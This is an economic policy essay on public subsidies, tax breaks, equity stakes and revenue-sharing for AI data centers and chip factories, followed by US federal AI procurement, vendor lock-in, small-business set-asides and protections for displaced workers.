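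The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help build and equip American chip factories. The government normally paid each grant in stages as construction and production advanced. The act also created a tax credit for 25 percent of a chip factory's cost, and the 2025 tax law raised the credit to 35 percent. The increase is worth $1 billion on a $10 billion factory. Unlike the grants, which have a fixed budget, the credit grows with company spending, as the state exemptions do.

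### Does the support produce more or cheaper AI?

National capacity is the best argument for federal support. A government may want chips and data centers at home in case a war or an export ban cuts off foreign supplies, and a company has no reason to pay for that security. This argument applies well to grants for chip factories, but poorly to state tax exemptions if they mainly move data centers from one state to another.

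The write-off probably increases investment only slightly. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 changes made business investment about 2.3 percent cheaper, which would increase it by about 1.4 percent. On that estimate, companies would have bought nearly all the qualifying equipment anyway. Companies racing to build AI data centers could respond even less, since many are short of electricity rather than money.

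Users could also gain if cheaper equipment lowers the price of AI, as the incidence formula predicts for goods that factories can make more of. But the possible gain is small. In Texas, the exemption and write-off together cut the after-tax cost of a server by about 9 percent. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47 percent a quarter, so even if owners passed on the entire saving, it would equal about two weeks of that decline.

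Most of the direct benefit goes to a few large owners. Five companies received 82 percent of the value of Virginia's exemption in 2023, according to a state audit cited in The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). The institute campaigns for higher public spending, but official data support its broader point that few companies benefit. Only 56 claimed the exemption in 2025. Acreage payments were similarly concentrated among planters because the government paid for assets that only they owned. Data centers, however, bring tax revenue to their localities and do not directly displace tenants.

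### Caps, clawbacks and electricity bills

Governments can attach conditions to their support, but the cotton contract's clause protecting tenants did little because planters' neighbors judged whether the planters had complied. Some conditions that governments could impose on AI companies are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Condition | What officials must check | How a company could get around it |
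|---|---|---|
| Cap per recipient | Who controls each applicant | Divide the project among subsidiaries |
| Clawback | Jobs and investment | Benefit for years before an audit |
| Ratepayer protection | The full cost of supplying the site | Leave before the utility recovers its costs |
| Reserved computing time | Type of chip, hours and users | Supply old chips or unpopular hours |
| Equity stake | The register of shares | Move profits to a part of the business the public doesn't own |
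| Household fund | Money going in and out | Persuade legislators to reduce the contributions |

A cap on each company's tax break would save a lot of money where a few companies get most of the benefit. If five companies got 82 percent of Virginia's $1.94 billion in 2025, as they did in 2023, they averaged $318 million each. Limiting each to $100 million would have saved almost $1.1 billion, assuming none of them left. A data center owner could avoid the cap by putting every building in a separate company, much as farms formed partnerships. Congress addressed this problem in an older federal write-off for smaller firms, set at $2.5 million for 2025, by treating corporations under common control as one taxpayer. The write-off also shrinks once a firm buys more than $4 million of equipment in a year, so the largest buyers get nothing.

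In 2026 Virginia's state senate tried to end the sales-tax exemption for data centers. The final compromise kept the exemption but added a two-year tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity. The state will keep at most $600 million a year from the new tax, less than a third of what the exemption cost in 2025, and refund the rest.

Clawbacks make a company repay a subsidy if it breaks its promises. Texas gives data centers five years to create the required jobs but exempts their purchases from tax immediately. By July 2026 the state had audited only 20 of its 138 qualifying sites. Six of those had broken the terms, at least four by creating too few jobs, and will have to repay the tax. If the other sites broke the terms at the same rate, the total would be about 41, though the audited sites may not be typical.

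Promises about jobs seem harder to keep than promises about spending. *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025), by Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found that most of one group of subsidized projects met their investment goals, but only slightly more than a quarter met their job goals. Job goals can also be too low to matter. A Texas data center that buys $1 billion of equipment a year and employs the required 40 people saves almost $1.6 million a year in sales tax for each job.

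States could avoid most of these problems by collecting the tax first and refunding it after an audit. The company would then have to prove it had kept its promises, and the state would not have to recover money from a subsidiary that might no longer exist. Publishing each company's savings and job numbers would help too, but Virginia law forbids releasing figures that could identify a business. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* that Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to ban secrecy agreements between public agencies and data center developers. His plan would also end the state's last exemption for new data centers, but it needs the legislature's approval.

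Ferguson also wants data centers to bear the full cost of their power, and this may be the easiest duty to enforce because utility regulators already examine costs and set prices. The main risk is that a data center leaves early. If a utility spends $900 million on a plant meant to last 30 years and its main customer leaves after 10, other customers may have to pay the remaining $600 million. In November 2025 Virginia's regulators approved a 14-year contract for very large users of the state's biggest utility. These customers must pay for at least 60 percent of the generating capacity and 85 percent of the power-line capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not. This reduces the risk substantially, but the contract is shorter than the life of a plant.

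### Reserved computing time and the AI homestead

Under the Homestead Act of 1862, the federal government gave settlers 270 million acres of public land, much of it taken from Native Americans. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes an "AI Homestead" that would give ordinary people a share in AI's productive assets. Companies that receive major federal permits and support for data centers would have to contribute computing time to local pools. Entrepreneurs, schools and community colleges could use that time at below-market rates.

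The plan also includes training vouchers, insurance for people who lose their jobs to automation, and tax breaks for small businesses that use AI well. Federally supported ventures with enough "AI content" would have to give workers shares. People would also gain economic rights over the data they generate.

Navin Girishankar, who wrote the proposal, argues that communities have bargaining power because companies need their consent. Local opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in one quarter of 2025. Permits are a good place to use that power, since a company cannot open the site without them. As one precedent, railroads that received federal land had to carry mail at regulated rates.

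But Girishankar does not say how much computing time companies would have to contribute, and the promise would be easy to weaken. A company could offer five-year-old chips or hours when demand is low. As with Europe's gigafactories, a fixed share reserved before any commercial sales would be safer, and it should apply to the site's current chips. One percent of a 100,000-chip data center is 1,000 chips, which could support many small projects.

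The pools would also give people much less than the Homestead Act did. A homesteader who met the act's conditions owned the land and could sell it, pass it on or borrow against it. An hour of computing time is gone once someone uses it, and no bank would accept it as collateral. The proposal for worker shares comes closer to ownership, though "AI content" is as hard to define as the 20 percent threshold in Warner's bill. People can also use computing time over the internet from anywhere, so a town that already has cheap AI might prefer cash.

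### Equity stakes and payments to households

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money that Intel had been awarded but not yet received. It paid $20.47 a share for 433.3 million shares. If the share price doubles from that level, the public gains $8.9 billion, whereas an ordinary grant would bring no return of this kind. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

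The deal also canceled the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. The public gave up a right to penalize Intel for broken promises and got a share of the company's value instead. Shares are easier to collect on because nobody has to prove a breach, but they do not oblige Intel to build a factory or hire anyone. They also give the government a financial reason to favor Intel over its competitors when buying chips or writing regulations.

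*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, describes a proposal by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz for taxes that would give the public shares in AI companies. Such a tax would reach companies that currently make losses and therefore owe little tax on profits. If a company worth $500 billion issued the public new shares equal to 1 percent of the total, the public would immediately own a stake worth $5 billion. The company could reduce the value of that stake by moving its best business into a separate firm, so the tax would have to cover affiliates.

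A public fund could hold the shares and pay households from the returns. Norway invests its oil revenue in a public fund, and Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run returns from its reserves. Neither country pays every resident a regular dividend, but Alaska has paid one from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut that dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that legislators must approve the money each year. Payments from an AI fund could be cut in the same way unless the law guaranteed them.

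Sharing profits would not necessarily slow job losses, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows in a model of competing firms. If automation raises a firm's profit from $10 million to $11 million, a 30 percent profit tax leaves $7.7 million with automation and $7 million without, so the firm still automates. Giving the revenue to households does not change that choice. A tax on each task that a machine takes over could change it, because the firm would owe the tax only if it automated.

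### How much of AI's income would the public need?

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to become before public claims on its income could pay for a large benefit. The main example is $12,000 a year for every adult, or about 11 percent of US GDP. Let R be the income of the owners of automated systems as a share of GDP, c the part of it that goes to running costs and regulation, and Θ the fraction of the rest that the public captures through taxes, shares or fees. The benefit B, also as a share of GDP, is then:

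**B = Θ × (1 − c) × R**

Nayebi assumes that machines can do 42 percent of tasks and that running costs take 60 percent of AI income. The current value of Θ is 14.5 percent, based on an estimate of what US corporations actually pay in federal income tax. R rises with AI's productivity on the tasks it can do. With the other values that Nayebi uses, the productivity needed to fund the benefit, as a multiple of today's, is about:

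**γ\* = 1.56 × Θ^(−0.66)**

| Public capture (Θ) | Productivity needed for a benefit of 11% of GDP | AI income this requires | AI income needed for a benefit of 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 5.6 times today's | 190% of GDP | 86% of GDP |
| 33% | 3.2 times | 83% of GDP | 38% of GDP |
| 100% | 1.6 times | 28% of GDP | 13% of GDP |

Raising public capture from 14.5 to 33 percent lowers the productivity requirement by 2.3, while raising it further to 100 percent lowers the requirement by only another 1.7. Nayebi concludes that moderate capture gives most of the benefit and that governments do not need to nationalize AI companies.

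In the third column, which follows from Nayebi's own budget equation, AI owners earn 190 percent of GDP, which is impossible. With 14.5 percent capture and 60 percent costs, the government could collect at most 5.8 percent of GDP, however productive AI became. Nayebi's output equation is also flawed, because raising AI's productivity in it shrinks the economy. The multiples of 5.6 and 3.2 are therefore not reliable targets.

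The budget equation is still useful. With costs at 60 percent, the public would need to capture at least 27.5 percent of AI's remaining income to fund the full benefit, even if AI owners earned the whole of GDP. A benefit of 5 percent of GDP is much more realistic. Revenue rises in proportion to Θ, the share the public captures, so the equation does not show that moderate capture provides most of the money. The better argument for moderation is that very high taxes would discourage investment or drive it abroad, which Nayebi's calculation leaves out.

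Nayebi also finds that a benefit is easier to fund when a few companies dominate AI, because their high profits give the government more to tax. However, the public would pay for part of that benefit through higher prices. Competition would help users directly but leave less profit to share, so a government that breaks up a monopoly may need another source of money for household payments.

Nayebi subtracts subsidies for AI when measuring public capture. If a state collects $100 million from a data center's owner in a year and gives the owner a $60 million grant, the public has captured $40 million. A new household fund might therefore not raise public capture if the companies paying into it received tax breaks as large as their payments.

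## Government purchasing of AI

A government that buys AI at the price other customers pay is not subsidizing the seller. But the sale can be worth much more to the seller than the price, because it also brings steady revenue, a well-known customer to cite, some knowledge of how agencies work, and thousands of government employees who have learned to use the product. These gains are worth most to a company that expects to sell again, which helps explain why several companies supplied US federal agencies for a year at a dollar or less.

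### What the US government buys

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, made its first low-price agreements with AI companies in August 2025 under its OneGov program. Three of the largest, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since been changed or extended (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*; FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*; Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

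| Supplier | Introductory price | Terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half off usage charges until the end of 2028, no minimum spending |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage charges, no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 28, 2027, plus 20% off Google's own cloud services |

GSA credits OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, $1.4 billion of it from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. That comes to $400 per employee, or more than two years of the $15 monthly license fee that OpenAI is now waiving. A discount saves money only on what an agency would otherwise have bought, and agencies probably wouldn't have bought this much AI at full price.

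The defense contracts are larger. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and the Army can buy up to $10 billion of software and services over ten years from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The department may spend much less than these ceilings.

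The department later excluded Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August 2026. But the federal appeals court in Washington backed the company's removal. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. A government that is a major customer can therefore also remove a competitor from part of the market.

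### Federal rules against lock-in

Two White House budget office memos from April 2025 set the main rules for how agencies use and buy AI. Under M-25-21, which covers use, agencies must publish a list of their AI uses each year and stop any "high-impact" use that lacks the required safeguards, according to the National Law Review. In M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) tells agencies to protect themselves against lock-in, which means becoming so dependent on a supplier that leaving costs too much.

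Under M-25-22, contracts must make it easier to move data and models to another supplier, and must make licensing and prices clear. They must also bar the supplier from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data or the system's outputs unless the agency explicitly agrees. Agencies must be able to test the system regularly, using data the supplier hasn't seen.

A footnote in the memorandum lists pricing practices that agencies can reward when they compare bids, such as not requiring minimum spending and not tying one product to another. OpenAI's and Anthropic's new terms have no minimum, which fits this advice. Google's agreement combines AI with discounts on cloud services and office software, which gives agencies a reason to buy more from one company.

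M-25-22 also has large gaps. It does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI bought as part of a national security system, and it exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency that gets its AI through an office software package may therefore have less protection than one that buys a chatbot separately, even though the package could be harder to leave.

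The government has added more rules since then. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, carries out President Trump's order that agencies buy only AI models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Pentagon issued contract templates to apply the memorandum in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). GSA issued its own AI contract clause the same month, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected that a draft of the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Excluding it would have weakened one of the best protections against lock-in, because an agency can run an open model on several companies' machines. The final language included some of the changes industry groups wanted,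 according to Robles (2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

### Approval costs and bundles

Cloud services usually need a federal security approval, called FedRAMP, before agencies can use them. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported estimates of the cost of approval ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. A $1 million approval would take 1 percent of the revenue from $100 million of contracts but half the revenue from $2 million.

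Paperwork about a model can have a similar effect. According to the Pentagon's guidance, the companies closest to a model's original developer can usually provide more information about it. A small firm that builds a product on OpenAI's model has to get that information from OpenAI, which may be selling to the same agency.

Bundling favors companies that already sell other products. In 2025 Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for up to a year to agencies with its most expensive office software license. A start-up with a better assistant would have had to persuade those agencies to pay for it when they could use Copilot for free.

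GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026, about a year and a half after the program began (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The Maryland firm, (US)AI, will offer discounts until September 2028. It is unrelated to USAi, the government's own platform, which lets employees use several companies' models in one place. USAi makes switching between companies easier, but agencies now have to pay for it (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Because Gemini still costs 47 cents per agency, some agencies may decide they don't need a neutral platform.

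### The cost of a free year

Switching has a cost even when a contract allows it. Employees have to learn a new system, and technical staff have to reconnect it to the agency's data and get it approved. Let K be this cost per employee and T the length of the next contract in years. If the two products are equally good, the agency saves money by staying as long as the current supplier charges no more than:

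**Highest price = rival's price + K / T**

Suppose a department has 50,000 employees, a rival supplier would charge $180 per employee per year, and switching would cost $200 per employee. Under a two-year contract, the current supplier can charge up to $280 per employee per year before switching becomes cheaper. If the department got its first year free, it saved $9 million, but it could then pay $10 million more than the rival's price over the next two years. If portable data and common interfaces halved the switching cost, the department would overpay by at most $5 million and still save at least $4 million overall.

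An introductory price can therefore be a good deal for an agency that keeps its switching costs low, but it is harder on small competitors. To match it, a start-up would have to give up the same $9 million in revenue before earning anything, much as a farmer had to find a down payment before a tractor could save any money.

The Department of Health and Human Services has already had trouble leaving an AI supplier. It gave all its employees access to Anthropic's Claude in December 2025, when the price was $1. In October 2026, with that deal about to end, it announced that it would buy Claude without competition until it could run a competitive purchase. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department argued only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarizing. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement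 law scholar at George Washington University, called this reason questionable because those are fairly general chatbot services, and said the department appeared to be admitting its dependence.

That seems right, but the same department's experience suggests that dependence has limits. Earlier in the year, after the administration told agencies to stop using Anthropic, the Food and Drug Administration began moving its internal chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini. The cost of that move is not public. A week after the department's announcement, GSA also agreed on a 40 percent discount for every agency, so Anthropic could not easily charge the most dependent agencies more than others. However, Anthropic sets the list price to which the discount applies.

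When an agency pays for usage, its spending can be hard to control. The companies bill by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word, and a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. A 50 percent discount leaves the bill unchanged if staff respond by doubling their use. But if the contract sets no minimum, the agency can move some of its work to another supplier and see how that supplier performs before moving the rest.

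### How Europe does it

The European Union encourages agencies to offer contracts small enough for small firms to win, but generally doesn't allow them to reserve contracts for those firms. Under its 2014 procurement directive, an agency that doesn't divide a large contract into lots has to explain why. Agencies also normally can't require bidders to have annual revenue of more than twice the contract's value, so a firm with €1 million in revenue can compete for a €500,000 contract.

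The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help all customers, public and private, switch providers, and bans switching charges from January 12, 2027. The European Commission has also supported voluntary model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, which cover matters such as who may use the data.

The American approach depends more on each agency's negotiators. A US agency can get better terms than the law requires, but it can also sign a convenient contract and discover the switching costs later. A general ban on switching charges protects agencies with weak negotiators too, though it doesn't reduce the cost of retraining staff.

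### Evidence on switching and split contracts

In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded an investigation of cloud services, which found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the British market and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. It also found technical and commercial obstacles to switching, including fees for moving data out. The low switching rate alone doesn't prove lock-in, because some customers were surely satisfied with their provider.

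Exit fees are only part of what makes switching providers hard. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all announced in 2024 that they would stop charging them, but a customer whose software depends on one company's special features still has to rewrite it. The EU's ban on these fees in January will be a better test of how much they matter. If switching hardly rises among customers whose contracts are ending, the work of rewriting software is probably a bigger obstacle than the fees.

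Dependence on suppliers was a problem in government computing long before AI. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measureable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?*, studied federal agencies' purchases of mainframe computers. Agencies were more likely to buy from the company that had supplied their existing machines, even after accounting for other reasons to choose it. They also preferred machines compatible with what they had. That preference supports requiring common interfaces, but compatibility did not explain all of the incumbent's advantage. Staff who know a supplier may favor it even when its data is easy to move.

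Agencies can also divide work among suppliers. In 2019 the Defense Department awarded a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft alone. After a long legal fight with Amazon, it canceled the contract in 2021 and replaced it with the $9 billion one that four companies share. Splitting work doesn't have to cost much. If one supplier charges $100 for a task and another charges $104, giving the second 30 percent of the work raises the total bill by 1.2 percent, and the agency gets a second supplier that already knows its systems.

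Because the Pentagon had AI contracts with four companies, it still had three suppliers after it excluded Anthropic. But all of them were large or very well funded, so splitting contracts among suppliers can protect the buyer without spreading the gains to small firms.

### Do set-asides for small firms work?

The US government aims to give small businesses at least 23 percent of the money it spends on prime contracts. Contracting officers generally have to reserve a contract for small firms if they expect at least two capable ones to bid at fair prices. A firm that thinks an agency has ignored this rule can complain to GAO. Law360's *GAO Says NIH Improperly Passed Over Small Biz Set-Aside* reports that GAO recently found a decision by the National Institutes of Health not to reserve a contract unreasonable. This is a much better arrangement than the cotton program's, under which tenants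 had to complain to committees of planters.

The usual objection to set-asides is that they raise prices, and some good evidence supports it. Marion (2007), in *Are Bid Preferences Benign?*, studied California highway contracts. Small firms got a 5 percent preference on state-funded projects but none on federally funded ones. If the lowest bid from a large firm was $1 million, a small firm's bid of $1.04 million counted as $990,000 and won, and the state paid the extra $40,000. Marion found that costs were 3.8 percent higher with the preference, largely because efficient large firms were less likely to bid.

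A preference lets large firms compete, whereas a set-aside excludes them. Athey, Coey and Levin (2013) compared the two in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, using US Forest Service timber sales, where the government was the seller. They estimated that set-asides substantially reduced the government's revenue and often kept timber from the firms that valued it most, and that a subsidy would have helped small bidders at much less cost.

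Prices can also rise if small firms leave the market. *Small Business Set-Asides in Procurement Auctions* (Nakabayashi 2013) studied Japanese public construction, where about half the budget was reserved for small and medium-sized firms. It estimated that about 40 percent of those firms would leave without the set-asides, and that the lost competition would raise the government's costs by more than it saved by using efficient large firms. These estimates come from a model of firms' behavior rather than an actual repeal, so they are weaker evidence than the California comparison.

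Set-asides may also worsen contract performance. Cappelletti and Giuffrida (2022), in *Targeted Bidders in Government Tenders*, compared a decade of US federal contracts with and without set-asides, matching contracts that had been about equally likely to be reserved. The reserved contracts attracted more bidders but had more delays and cost overruns. They may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture, but the finding is a good reason to monitor small suppliers' performance closely.

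Small technology firms may gain more from contracts that let them propose their own ideas. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) studied the Air Force's research awards to small businesses by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff. When the Air Force let firms suggest any useful technology, winners later attracted more private investment and more military contracts outside the program. When it asked for a specific technology, winning mostly led to more awards from the same program.

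None of these studies covers AI, and construction is a poor guide to it in one respect, because a small road builder does much of the work itself, while a small AI firm may spend most of its revenue on a larger company's model. If a small firm wins a $1 million set-aside contract and pays OpenAI $700,000 for usage, it keeps only $300,000. An agency that wants to spread the gains should therefore ask how much of the money will go to the model's developer.

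On this evidence, when large and small firms can both do the work, a modest bid preference seems better than a set-aside. Set-asides make more sense for small trial contracts, where a failure does little harm and a new firm can build a track record. Dropping unnecessary requirements and sharing the cost of security approval might help even more, because they let small firms compete without excluding anyone.

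### What can purchasing do for workers?

Agencies are employers as well as customers, so an AI system may save public money by eliminating public jobs. M-25-22 directs agencies to include contract terms on intellectual property, privacy, vendor lock-in and testing, but none for employees whose tasks the system takes over. OpenAI's federal agreement includes training, which helps employees use the product but doesn't guarantee that they keep their jobs.

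A contract with an AI supplier is a weak way to protect an agency's employees. A supplier such as OpenAI cannot control whom the agency dismisses, and employees who haven't signed the contract may be unable to enforce it, as sharecroppers who sued in Arkansas found. A law or union agreement that binds the agency directly would protect them better. New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, for example, restricts state agencies' use of AI to displace employees or reduce their hours.

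Governments have attached worker protections to public money for equipment before. Since 1964, transit agencies that receive federal grants have had to protect employees harmed by the funded projects. Under the standard terms, a worker moved to a lower-paid job can receive the difference in pay for up to six years. In 2001 GAO surveyed transit agencies about these requirements, and most reported minimal effects on their costs and operations. This is some evidence that such terms are workable, but the answers came from agencies, so they don't show how well the terms protected workers.

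The savings from AI could often pay for similar protection. Suppose an agency saves $6 million a year by spending $2 million a year on a system that replaces 100 jobs costing $80,000 each. Giving every displaced worker six months' pay would cost at most $4 million, paid once, leaving savings of at least $2 million in the first year and $6 million a year after that. The agency could instead eliminate the jobs as people retire, which would cost more at first but avoid dismissals.

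Either approach could fail if an agency loses staff before it buys AI. In 2025 the federal government's chief information officer said the administration hoped AI could make up for staff it had already lost. A rule against replacing current employees would not help people who left before the purchase. To cover them, the rule would have to compare staffing with its level well before the purchase, and someone outside the agency would have to check the numbers.
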